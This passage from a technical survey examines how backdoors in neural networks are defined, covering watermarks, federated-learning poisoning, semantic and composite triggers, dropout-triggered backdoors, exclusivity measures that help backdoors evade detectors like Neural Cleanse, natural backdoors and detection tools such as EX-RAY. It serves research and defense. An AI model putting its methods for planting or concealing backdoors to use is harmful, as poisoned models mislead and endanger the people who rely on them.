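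The definition has its own trivial case, in which every imperfect classifier has a backdoor. For any imperfect classifier f, let S be the set of inputs it gets wrong and let w(x) = f(x). Both conditions then hold with no errors. Adi and colleagues avoid this with a weak condition on the backdoor's origin. Their backdooring algorithm takes (S, w) as an input and returns the network, so someone must choose the trigger set before the algorithm runs.

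### Watermarks

Adi and colleagues wanted the definition for building watermarks. They drew 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class, and trained networks on these images along with the ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way from scratch gave all 100 images their assigned labels, while a network without the watermark did so for 7. Clean accuracy was 93.81 percent with the watermark and 93.42 percent without it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network without the watermark gave the assigned label to one of the 100 images.

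Before any dispute, the owner publishes cryptographic commitments to the images and labels. These keep the images and labels secret until the owner reveals them, and prevent the owner from changing them. Without these commitments, a false claimant could collect errors made by someone else's network and present them as a watermark, which is the trivial case again.

The watermark meets both conditions, so it is a backdoor, even though whoever planted it owns the network and harms nobody. The definition doesn't take purpose into account. The labels are "wrong" only because h is undefined on abstract images, so any label differs from it. Adi and colleagues' "strong" backdoors must also be hard to remove, meaning roughly that removing one while keeping the network accurate is no quicker than training an accurate network from an arbitrary starting point. This requirement would protect an attacker's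 backdoor from the network's users just as it protects an owner's watermark from thieves.

### Objects already in the scene

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes semantic backdoors, which make a network give an output chosen by the attacker on unmodified inputs. The attack targets federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. A single malicious participant scaled up its update a hundredfold so that averaging would not cancel it out.

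In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. CIFAR-10 contains 30 images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of vertically striped walls, and the attacker trained on all but three of each. Success on the backdoor task reached almost 100 percent immediately after the one malicious update, then declined gradually. They measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out images, so the result is weak evidence about green cars in general.

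An attacker can choose a trigger feature that only he can supply, such as a special hat, or one that occurs without him, in which case he does not decide when the backdoor fires. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. He would have to alter hundreds of billboards to do this with adversarial examples, but would not have to do anything after training if he used a semantic backdoor.

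The pair definition cannot express a backdoor triggered by green cars in unmodified photographs. If nobody changes the input, T(x) = x, and the two equations require the network to output both "car" and "bird" for the same photograph. Defining T as a function that repaints cars green would not describe the attack, because nobody applies that function. The trigger-set definition takes S to be all images of green cars and w(x) to be "bird". However, every image must then be either in S or outside it, and people may be unsure whether a turquoise car counts as green. This problem doesn't arise when S consists of 100 stored images.

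Another of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples does not clearly meet the requirement that the label be wrong. They trained a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". That is a good completion, and the sentence has no single correct next word. The backdoor fits the definition only if h is undefined on that input, as it is for abstract images.

Not all later papers use "semantic" in this sense. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the attacker uses an image-editing model to add a realistic feature, such as black sunglasses on a person's face. That edit is a trigger function, so the pair definition applies again. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) defines the attacker's aim as minimizing the network's total loss on data from two distributions, one benign and one backdoored. This covers both kinds of trigger, because the backdoored distribution may contain stamped images or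 untouched photographs of green cars.

### Combinations of ordinary features

The trigger can also be a combination of things that the network already recognizes. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a face recognizer that identifies persons A and B correctly when either appears alone, but outputs "C" when both are in the picture, regardless of which photographs of them are used. It also describes a backdoored object detector that reports a traffic light when the image shows a person holding an umbrella overhead.

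Lin and colleagues plant the backdoor by combining pictures of A and B and labeling the result C. Because the network might learn to respond to the visible seam between the pictures, they also combine pictures of the same person and label the result correctly. Across seven tasks, the attack succeeded 76.5 percent of the time on average and reduced accuracy by 0.5 percent. A typical patch succeeds much more often. Veldanda and Garg's combination of a triangle and a square worked 99.9 percent of the time, but those shapes were not part of the original images.

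A trigger function for the composite attack would have to take several photographs as inputs. The target mapping η also fails, because a picture of both A and B has no single true label. In the trigger-set definition, S contains every picture that shows both A and B, and for each x in S, h(x) is undefined and w(x) = C.

### Neurons switched off at run time

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a backdoor triggered by the network's internal state rather than by its input. The attack uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. The attacker picks one or more target neurons and, in some training batches, switches off exactly these and replaces the correct labels with the target label. Networks normally run without dropout after training, but the attacker leaves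 it on at a very low rate. Whenever dropout happens to switch off all the target neurons, the network outputs the target label, whatever the input.

If n target neurons lie in one layer and the dropout rate is R, the backdoor fires with probability Rⁿ per query. Salem and colleagues mostly used one neuron and a dropout rate of 0.1 percent, so the backdoor fires on average once in 1,000 queries. The attacker repeats a query until it fires, and with these settings the chance that it fires at least once in q queries is 1 − 0.999^q.

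| Queries | Predicted chance of firing | Prediction if a tenth of the images already get the target label | Measured success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39 percent | 45 percent | about 46 percent |
| 1,500 | 78 percent | 80 percent | about 80 percent |
| 2,500 | 92 percent | 93 percent | about 92 percent |

The second prediction fits better, which suggests that the measured rate includes images of the target class. This would be the same counting error discussed earlier for trigger functions. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, and by 1.1 points on a dataset of faces.

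An attacker who also fixes the seed of the random number generator can count queries and predict which one will activate the backdoor, so the attack needs only one query. The attacker can also query the network until just before that point, so that the next user receives the wrong answer.

As written, neither definition covers the attack. For the pair definition, T is again the identity, and Adi and colleagues require a classifier whose output depends only on the network and the input. The trigger-set definition covers the attack if S contains pairs (x, r), where r records which neurons are off. The "triggerless" backdoor's trigger is then any r in which the target neurons are off. But the backdoor then depends on how the network is run as well as on its weights, since the same weights run without dropout never give the backdoor response.

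| Case | Trigger function and target mapping | Trigger set with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | Yes | Yes |
| Owner's watermark of 100 abstract images | Only if T replaces the whole image | Yes |
| Green cars, unmodified | No | Yes |
| Two people in one picture | Only if T takes several pictures | Yes |
| Dropped neurons | No | Only if S includes the network's state |

### Exclusivity

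Both definitions describe the trigger the attacker intended, but a network may also respond to other triggers. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) call a backdoor exclusive to the extent that only the intended trigger, or something very close to it, activates it. Let t be the original trigger and t′ = t + δ a perturbed one, with δ ≠ 0.

- t′ is a fuzzy trigger if an input carrying t′ gets the same label as it does with t.
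- t′ is an ineffective trigger if the label is different, for an input that does not already get the target label without a trigger.
- The trigger upper bound β is the size of the largest perturbation among all fuzzy triggers. Any larger perturbation makes the trigger ineffective.

Let b be the size of the largest perturbation that the range of pixel values allows. It moves each trigger pixel to whichever end of the range is farther away. For N trigger pixels with values in a range of width r,

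exclusivity = 1 − (β/b)^(r√N)

If β = b, even the most distorted version of the trigger works, and exclusivity is 0. Exclusivity rises steeply as β falls below b because of the exponent, which is 10 for a trigger of 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. In that case, a backdoor that tolerates 95 percent of the largest possible perturbation has an exclusivity of 40 percent, and one that tolerates 80 percent has an exclusivity of 89 percent.

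Qiu and colleagues raise exclusivity by adding "cover" images to the poisoned training data. These carry the trigger with a random 20 percent of it masked out, and they keep their correct labels. WaNet's images with a disturbed warp served a similar purpose. An attacker who controls the training as well as the data can add a loss term that moves the network's internal features for triggered images toward the target class and those for cover images toward their true class. The CIFAR-10 results, as exclusivity in percent, were:

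| Attack | Ordinary version | With cover images | With cover images and the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.00 | 84.55 | 87.09 |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | 0.99 | 16.18 | 20.06 |
| Input-aware patterns | 6.18 | 29.67 | 36.71 |
| Invisible noise made for each image | 21.98 | 23.73 | 27.33 |

The attack success rate stayed above 97 percent throughout. Neural Cleanse and STRIP detected the ordinary BadNets patch but not the exclusive versions. Fewer patches activate an exclusive backdoor, so Neural Cleanse has fewer to find.

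Most of the score's rise from 0 to 87 percent comes from the steep exponent. The trigger upper bound for the BadNets patch fell only from 7.76 to 6.68 (14 percent) with cover images and to 6.36 (18 percent) with the extra loss. Qiu and colleagues estimate the bound by a search, and if the search misses the largest fuzzy trigger, the backdoor looks more exclusive than it is. A simpler version of their search put the ordinary patch's bound at 5.13 instead of 7.76. The score also ignores working triggers elsewhere in the image, because δ changes only the pixels the trigger covers.

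The input-aware row shows that "exclusive" has two meanings. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), exclusiveness means that a trigger made for one image fails on another. The input-aware attack mostly has this property but scores only 6 percent on Qiu and colleagues' measure, because a badly distorted version of an image's own pattern still works on that image.

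### The intended trigger or every input that works

Suppose an attacker plants a yellow square as the trigger, and an orange square also sets off the backdoor. If S is the set of images with a yellow square, Adi and colleagues' definition counts the network's mistakes on images with an orange square as ordinary errors outside S. These errors barely affect the first condition, which averages over all ordinary inputs, because very few of those inputs contain orange squares. A network with an exclusivity of 0 percent can therefore satisfy the definition just as well as one with 87 percent.

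Whether a defense has removed a backdoor depends on whether the definition covers only the intended trigger or every input that has the same effect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after defenses had cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. Those defenses removed the backdoor under the first definition but left most of it in place under the second. The paper uses the second and describes the backdoor as a region in the network's internal features that many different inputs can reach. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had already built working triggers without the original trigger or the training data. They computed adversarial images for a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person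 then picked out colors or cropped pieces to use as triggers.

The second view leaves the backdoor's boundary unclear. Networks without backdoors also have adversarial examples and universal patches, so "every input that works" includes inputs that would have worked without an attack. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that a standard search for adversarial examples, aimed at the target label, also produced triggers with comparable success. It compared the direction of these changes with an estimated backdoor direction in the network's features, and found that following either can lead to the same region. This is some evidence that the triggers exploit the backdoor, but a definition would still need a cutoff for how closely the directions must match.

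It helps to distinguish the planted set, which someone chose in advance, from the working set, which contains every input that gets the attacker's output when it shouldn't. An owner proving a watermark needs only the planted set, and other images that the network happens to label "automobile" don't weaken the claim. A defender needs the working set, excluding inputs that a network without a backdoor would also get wrong. Exclusivity compares the two sets near the original trigger. Adi and colleagues' definition could include it through a third condition, that inputs with a trigger perturbed beyond a stated size get their true labels, but this requires a measure of distance between triggers. Pixels provide one for patches, but there is no obvious equivalent for green cars or for phrases that trigger a language model's backdoor. Some later definitions instead use a yes-or-no function, the verifier,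 to decide what counts as a trigger.

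## Backdoors as features of the training data

Khaddaj and colleagues start from the training data, whereas the definitions so far describe a finished network or the inputs that activate its backdoor. They argue that a trigger is a feature of the data, just as ears and whiskers are features of cat pictures. If they are right, someone with both the data and the network may still be unable to tell whether a feature is a backdoor, because that depends on how the feature got into the data.

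### An attack defined on a training set

Khaddaj and colleagues fix a learning algorithm and a clean training set S of labeled examples. The attacker sees S and picks a subset S_P of at most α|S| examples to alter, where the attack budget α is typically about 1 percent. He leaves the rest, S_C, unchanged. To each example in S_P he applies a function τ that can change both the image and its label. If T is the trigger function and η the target mapping, then τ(x, y) = (T(x), η(y)). The altered examples P = τ(S_P) replace S_P in the training set.

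They measure performance on an example by the margin, which is the score the network gives to the example's label minus the highest score it gives to any other label. A positive margin means that the network outputs the example's label. Perf(A → B) is the average margin, on the examples in B, of a network trained on A. For a set S′ of inputs that interest the attacker, the attack should have two properties:

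- **Effectiveness:** Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large, so the network gives triggered inputs the attacker's labels.
- **Imperceptibility:** Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′), so the network does about as well on clean inputs as one trained on the unaltered data.

Imperceptibility here refers to accuracy on clean inputs, not to how the poisoned images look. Both properties depend on the learning algorithm, so an attack using the same poisoned images can succeed against one training procedure and fail against another.

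The definition does not require a backdoor to come from altered data. It describes an attacker who alters the data, but the budget only sets a maximum. If he alters nothing, S_C ∪ P is just S and imperceptibility holds automatically. Effectiveness then requires only that a network trained on clean data assign the attacker's label to triggered inputs.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that takes an input and returns 1 or 0. For example, a feature might return 1 when an image contains cat ears. Every trigger function T defines a feature φ_p, which returns 1 on the images that T can produce and 0 on all others. The support of a feature is the set of training examples on which it returns 1, so the support of φ_p includes all the poisoned examples.

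They give three examples of triggers that look like ordinary features. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept the label "cat". Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to classify a picture from another class as "cat" if it had a hat. The altered pictures are still correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

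Even when the training set is unmodified, adding a tennis ball to an ordinary picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues note that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack, and their own definition does when S_P is empty. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to pictures from other classes made networks more likely to classify them as "deer".

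The tennis ball is a less clear case than the hat. A picture of a dog wearing a hat contains no cat, so "cat" is a wrong answer, but a picture of a dog with a tennis ball contains both objects, so "tennis ball" is not clearly wrong. Pictures of two people in the composite attack had the same ambiguity.

### Why detection needs assumptions

From these examples Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that finding poisoned examples without any assumptions is an ill-defined task. Their argument has roughly these steps:

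- Every trigger defines a feature of the data.
- Some of these features also occur in data that nobody tampered with.
- An attacked training set can therefore look like one that someone collected honestly.
- A detector that receives only the training set must treat two identical sets alike, whoever made them.
- The detector can therefore separate planted features from natural ones only by assuming something about honest data or about attacks.

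Every trigger defines a feature because the definition counts any yes-or-no function as a feature, even "is identical to training image 17." Khaddaj and colleagues say their results would also hold, with minor changes, for a restricted class of valid features, but they do not specify such a class.

They do not state the conclusion as a theorem, but a short argument proves a version of it. If we know nothing about how honest data are distributed, honest collection might produce training sets with exactly the same probabilities as the attack does. Any detector, however much computing power it had, would then flag honest and attacked sets equally often, so its answer would carry no information. Cryptographic indistinguishability differs because it concerns only efficient algorithms.

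We do know something about honest data, however, and how closely an attacked set can resemble an honest one is an empirical question. The hats are only partial evidence of this resemblance. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the pasted images as at least somewhat realistic and suggest that better editing could make them look unmodified. In the stop-sign attack, every poisoned sign has an obviously wrong label, so a person who knows what a stop sign is could find those examples by looking, assuming only that honest labels are mostly correct. The argument shows that no detector works against every attack on every kind of data, but it leaves open how well a detector can do against a particular attack on photographs.

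### Four assumptions in existing defenses

Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds of assumption in earlier defenses, and each can fail.

Many defenses assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features, and remove the outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a distribution of known form, such as a bell curve, and an adversary chooses the rest. The distribution of photographs has no known form. An attacker who knows about the defense can also plant a backdoor without creating separate groups.

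Other defenses assume something about the trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes the trigger is small, so an attacker can evade this defense with a larger one that is still hard to recognize as a trigger, such as the hat.

A defense called inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. This is plausible when the poisoned examples have wrong labels. But in a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers only to images that already belong to the target class, without changing their labels, so the network can still learn something true about the class from the poisoned images.

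The last assumption is that a network can reach good accuracy using only features that appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. One defense that relies on this assumption splits the training set into parts, trains a network on each part, and takes a vote. A poisoned image can change at most one vote. If 150 of 250 networks classify an image as a dog and 100 classify it as a cat, an attacker needs at least 25 poisoned images to produce a tie, so 24 cannot change the result. But each network is trained on only 1/250 of the data, and many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited number of poisoned images at competitive accuracy.

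### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength by how much the trained network changes when one more example with that feature is added.

The output function g_φ(k) is an average margin. Take a training example z that has the feature φ. Train networks on random subsets of the training set that leave out z and contain exactly k other examples with φ. Then average the margin on z over these networks, and over all choices of z. The k-strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

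s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

As an invented example, suppose four training images have a red square and the attacker's label "airplane". For any one of them, the training subset can contain any number of the other three.

| Other red-square images in training (k) | Average margin for "airplane", g(k) | Strength, s(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | |

With no other red squares in training, the best-scoring other label outscores "airplane" by 6 on average. With two or more, "airplane" scores highest. The strengths add up to 9, the attack's total effect on the margin. If the margins for an ordinary feature such as "contains sky" were 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2, its strengths would be 0.1, 0 and 0.1.

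Khaddaj and colleagues measured the strength of a real trigger on CIFAR-10. They put a small red square on a random 1 percent of the training images, relabeled these as class 0, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned data. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in a network's training half, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

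These measurements cover only a narrow range of k. The training set has 50,000 images, so 500 were poisoned, and nearly every random half contains between 215 and 285 of them. The experiment therefore measures the trigger's strength near k = 250 and provides little evidence about the effect of the first few poisoned images.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

Let p be the number of training examples with the trigger. When the networks train on random halves of the data, the assumption is that, at k = p/2, the trigger is stronger by at least some δ > 0 than every other feature that appears in exactly p examples.

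Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's success. A network trained without poisoned examples should do badly on triggered inputs, and one trained with all of them should do well. The strengths add up to the difference, so at least one must be large. They also argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. Under this second argument, the origin condition is effectively dropped, because a feature's rank depends on how useful it would be to an attacker, regardless of who put it there.

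The argument from success shows only that the strength is large for some k, but the assumption requires it to be large at the particular k that the random subsets produce. The results below show that in one of the paper's own experiments, the strength is large for some k but not for that one.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels. A datamodel gives each training example a weight for its effect on the margin on a given image z, and predicts that margin by summing the weights of the examples in a training subset. These subsets all have the same size, so adding an example with a feature means removing one without it. The strength of a feature is therefore approximately the average weight of the examples that have it minus the average weight of those that don't, averaged over all images z with the feature.

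If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin relative to the error of the datamodels, then the p poisoned examples are guaranteed to be the only group of p examples that maximizes a particular sum of weights. This assumption is demanding because any yes-or-no function counts as a feature, so the trigger must be stronger than the feature defined by any other group of p training images.

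The exact maximization is computationally hard and requires knowing p. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start with 1,000 random groups at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images, and swap images in and out of each group as long as the sum improves. Images that often end up in the final groups get a high score. The defense removes the 10 percent of images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

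They tested it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four used relabeled images and, between them, two kinds of trigger. The other four were clean-label attacks, and in two of these the attacker distorted the images adversarially before adding the trigger. The first results column gives the probability, as a percentage, that the trigger's estimated effect is larger on a random poisoned image than on a random clean one, so random guessing would score 50.

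| Attack | Poisoned share | Poisoned image ranked above clean one | Attack success before defense | Attack success after defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled, one trigger | 1.5 percent | 99.9 | 87.9 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Relabeled, same trigger | 5 percent | 60.9 | 96.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Relabeled, other trigger | 1.5 percent | 98.0 | 50.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Relabeled, other trigger | 5 percent | 97.7 | 99.2 percent | 2.3 percent |
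| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5 percent | 99.9 | 15.7 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Clean-label, distorted | 5 percent | 99.9 | 58.6 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 5 percent | 97.0 | 26.1 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 10 percent | 98.3 | 50.6 percent | 3.4 percent |

The score of 60.9 is a counterexample to the assumption. With 2,500 poisoned images, a random half contained about 1,250, and by then the margin had stopped rising, so the trigger had a strength of essentially zero even though it worked almost perfectly. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30 percent subsets instead, the score rose to 99.34, and they used this setting for the defense against that attack. They could make this correction because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to choose the subset size without that knowledge.

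Inverse self-paced learning left a lower attack success rate than the new defense in six of the eight cases, always below 1 percent. In the other two, the undistorted clean-label attacks, it left 9.9 and 26.1 percent. Attacks of this kind can violate its assumption. The new defense's results varied less across the eight attacks, but it removed many clean images. With 750 poisoned images, deleting 10 percent of the data discards at least 4,250 clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

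### Later evidence on strong features

Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the strongest-feature assumption, though neither tests the defense. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) use "strength" to mean how far the trigger shifts a training image, and they keep the test-time trigger fixed. They trained a network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5 percent of the data poisoned by a 2-by-2-pixel corner trigger. As they strengthened the training trigger, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy increased.

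For a simpler classifier fitted by least squares, they prove that its response to the trigger is approximately Aa/(B + Ca²) for a training trigger of strength a. The response peaks at a = √(B/C), which is 2 when B = 1 and C = 0.25. For losses that flatten out once an example is safely correct, such as the logistic loss, the response falls when the training trigger is too strong because strongly marked images become easy to classify and then hardly influence the fit.

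The training trigger that stands out most is not always the best one for the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues measure k-strength on training images with the training trigger, but an attack's effectiveness depends on the trigger used at test time. If the two triggers differ, they can no longer infer from a successful attack that the feature is strong.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that adds a fixed, faint pattern to training images. Poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04 percent of the training set, gave a success rate of up to 95.72 percent. This partly supports the strongest-feature assumption, because the whole rise in the margin comes from 20 images, so at least one must have a large effect. But Khaddaj and colleagues tested no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned images, and natural features can also be both rare and strong. They note that adding one image of a rare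 dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A defense that removes the strongest features could remove the breed's few photographs along with, or instead of, the poisoned images.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

If natural features can work as triggers, a definition can simply drop the origin condition. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* takes this approach, by analogy with software, where a flaw is exploitable whether a programmer put it there on purpose or by mistake. A network f has a backdoor, for a victim class and a target label t, if someone can find a trigger function T such that

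- f's average loss on clean inputs is at most a small threshold,
- f's average loss on T(x), measured against t, is at most another small threshold for inputs x from the victim class, and
- people's labels for T(x) and for x differ, on average, by at most a third small threshold.

The loss is small when answers match the labels. In practice, the paper replaces people's labels with a limit on how far T may move an input in a chosen space.

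The researchers downloaded 56 normally trained models, of which 40 classify images, 14 classify text and two analyze software code. For each kind of planted attack on images, they searched for a trigger of the same form by optimizing it on a small set of images, usually 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet. They accepted only triggers no larger than the planted ones. All 56 models had at least one natural backdoor. The search found 315 in total, while three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65.

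One of these triggers, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, made an ImageNet classifier give the target label to 93.82 percent of 50,000 validation images. It had about one-fifth the area of a planted patch used for comparison. Adding another trigger, the word "tomatoes," made a text classifier label about 90 percent of positive movie reviews negative.

On 20 CIFAR-10 models, average success rates ranged from 31.5 percent for warps like WaNet's to 99.95 percent for combinations of two images. The other nine forms averaged between 58 and 96 percent. These are the best results among five or six target labels. They were measured on the whole test set, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10 percent, as in the earlier digit example.

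The 99.95 percent result probably reflects the changed content of the images, and the paper calls it unsurprising. The trigger covers half of a picture with half of a picture from another class, which is a milder version of replacing the whole image. Someone who sees half a car and half an airplane may not call it a car, so the trigger arguably fails the condition on people's labels. The result for warps was low, and the paper concludes that natural backdoors of this type do not exist in the wild. A network that responds reliably to a warp has therefore probably been tampered with.

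The paper also gives evidence that natural triggers come from the data. The researchers built four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on networks with different architectures trained on the same data. Most worked more than 70 percent of the time, and the weakest worked on about half the test images for three of the networks. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' view that triggers are features of the training set. A later paper, *Isolate Trigger* (2025), reports natural triggers in clean models with success rates of 81.42 percent on handwritten digits, 73.66 percent on traffic signs and 90.48 percent on faces.

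### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Anyone who keeps the origin condition needs a way to check it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, try to do this from the trained network and a few clean images. In one of their examples, a 25-by-25-pixel patch makes a clean ImageNet classifier label 78 percent of hummingbird images as juncos. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. Liu and colleagues regard such a trigger as natural because it consists of features that distinguish the two birds, and they treat a trigger made of other features as planted.

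EX-RAY works on triggers that another program has already found. For a victim class V and a target class T, it compares the network's activations at one of its inner layers. It searches for the smallest set of neurons such that copying their values from T images to V images makes the network answer T, and copying them the other way makes it answer V. The result is a mask M₁ with a value between 0 and 1 for each group of neurons. EX-RAY then computes a second mask, M₂, by comparing V images with the same images after adding the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

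Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Suppose there are five groups of neurons, β = 0.8, and the mask M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8), the overlap is 1.8, which exceeds 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, so the trigger is natural. If M₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2, which is below 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the trigger counts as planted. A trigger can also count as natural if each mask works in place of the other on more than 80 percent of the images. A network is clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

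Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on networks from TrojAI, a competition run by a US intelligence research agency in which entrants identify networks with planted backdoors. The organizers used colored polygons for some triggers and photo filters for others. Liu and colleagues searched for triggers with a scanner called ABS and let it accept large ones so that it would produce many natural triggers for EX-RAY to remove.

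| Round and planted trigger | Networks, planted / clean | Clean networks flagged, ABS alone | Clean networks flagged, with EX-RAY | Planted backdoors missed, ABS alone | Planted backdoors missed, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 276 / 552 | 39.5 percent | 3.4 percent | 8.0 percent | 28.3 percent |
| 2, filter | 276 / 552 | 53.1 percent | 5.8 percent | 5.8 percent | 26.1 percent |
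| 3, polygon | 252 / 504 | 41.3 percent | 9.1 percent | 6.7 percent | 20.6 percent |
| 3, filter | 252 / 504 | 66.3 percent | 7.7 percent | 15.5 percent | 40.9 percent |
| 4, polygon | 143 / 504 | 70.4 percent | 10.5 percent | 4.2 percent | 26.6 percent |
| 4, filter | 361 / 504 | 74.6 percent | 9.1 percent | 8.3 percent | 33.0 percent |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but ABS and EX-RAY together then missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the planted backdoors. The combined system did better than ABS alone on the competition's hidden test networks too.

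Liu and colleagues describe a planted backdoor that EX-RAY missed, in which the trigger was a red polygon and a red border was one of the main differences between the two classes. They also describe a clean network that EX-RAY flagged, in which the two classes were so similar that small, arbitrary changes resembling neither class could turn an image of one into the other. Liu and colleagues also trained an attack to make triggered images produce the same internal activations as images of the target class. At the strongest usable setting, the false alarm rate on clean networks reached 65 percent, although the attacked network's accuracy fell to 82 percent.

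### Whether the definition needs a planter

The origin condition determines which results in the table count as errors. On the round 2 polygon networks, ABS flagged 254 networks with planted backdoors and 218 clean ones. If a backdoor must be planted, 218 of the 472 flags are false alarms. If planting is not required, and the triggers are small and reliable enough, all 472 flags are correct and EX-RAY makes mistakes by removing flags.

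EX-RAY's results do not support a definition that ignores whether someone planted the backdoor. Liu and colleagues could compute its error rates only because the organizers knew which networks they had poisoned. The results do show that planting often leaves traces in a network, but EX-RAY classifies triggers by their content, which is only a proxy for their origin. An attacker who deliberately trained a network to respond to a junco's beak would have planted a trigger that EX-RAY classifies as natural. If a few junco photos in an honestly collected dataset had a photographer's logo on them and the network learned to rely on it, EX-RAY would probably classify the logo as planted.

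Khaddaj and colleagues' measurements cannot supply the missing condition either. If a backdoor counted as planted whenever removing the examples with its trigger made it disappear, so that g_φ(0) is low, the tennis ball would probably count as planted too, because its effect would disappear if every training image with a tennis ball were removed. Telling the two cases apart requires already knowing which images someone altered, which is what the condition would have to establish.

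The natural backdoors in all 56 models are the best argument for dropping the origin condition, since an attacker can exploit them without altering the training data. But if every model has a backdoor, saying that a particular model has one conveys very little. One would have to compare models by how many triggers they have, how small the triggers are and how often they work.

Some sources take a middle position. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that process program code, requires natural backdoors to come from features of the training data that the model learned by accident. This separates them from universal adversarial perturbations, which need not correspond to anything in the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, defines trojans, its word for backdoors, as malicious and intentional.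 It also describes "natural trojans", such as a learned link between cows and grassy backgrounds, which it says blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

The table applies each version of the origin condition on its own to four cases.

| Case | No condition | Comes from the training data | Planted on purpose | Planted with malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker pastes hats onto cats | In | In | In | In |
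| Owner trains in a watermark | In | In | In | Out |
| Tennis ball or antlers in honest data | In | In | Out | Out |
| Universal patch unrelated to the data | In | Out | Out | Out |

Whether a trigger is planted or natural also matters for repair. Liu and colleagues tried to remove natural triggers from five clean networks and planted ones from five poisoned networks by retraining each network on images with the trigger and the correct label. They measured success by how large a trigger had to be to work afterwards. For planted triggers, the average size rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. For natural ones, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The sample is small, and trigger size is a rough measure of repair. The difference is plausible, though, because a planted trigger usually has little to do with the network's ordinary task, while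 a natural one can consist of the features that the network uses to tell classes apart.

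## A backdoor as a secret key

The finished weights and the training data may not show whether someone planted a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a backdoor as a way of producing networks plus a secret that the producer keeps.

### Two algorithms, a key and a set of inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues start with classifiers that answer −1 or 1, such as "deny" or "approve" for a loan, and with inputs that are lists of d numbers. A γ-backdoor consists of

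- an efficient training algorithm, Backdoor, which draws labeled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier f and a backdoor key bk,
- an efficient algorithm, Activate, which takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, and
- a backdoor set S of inputs, such that f(Activate(x; bk)) = −f(x) for every x in S.

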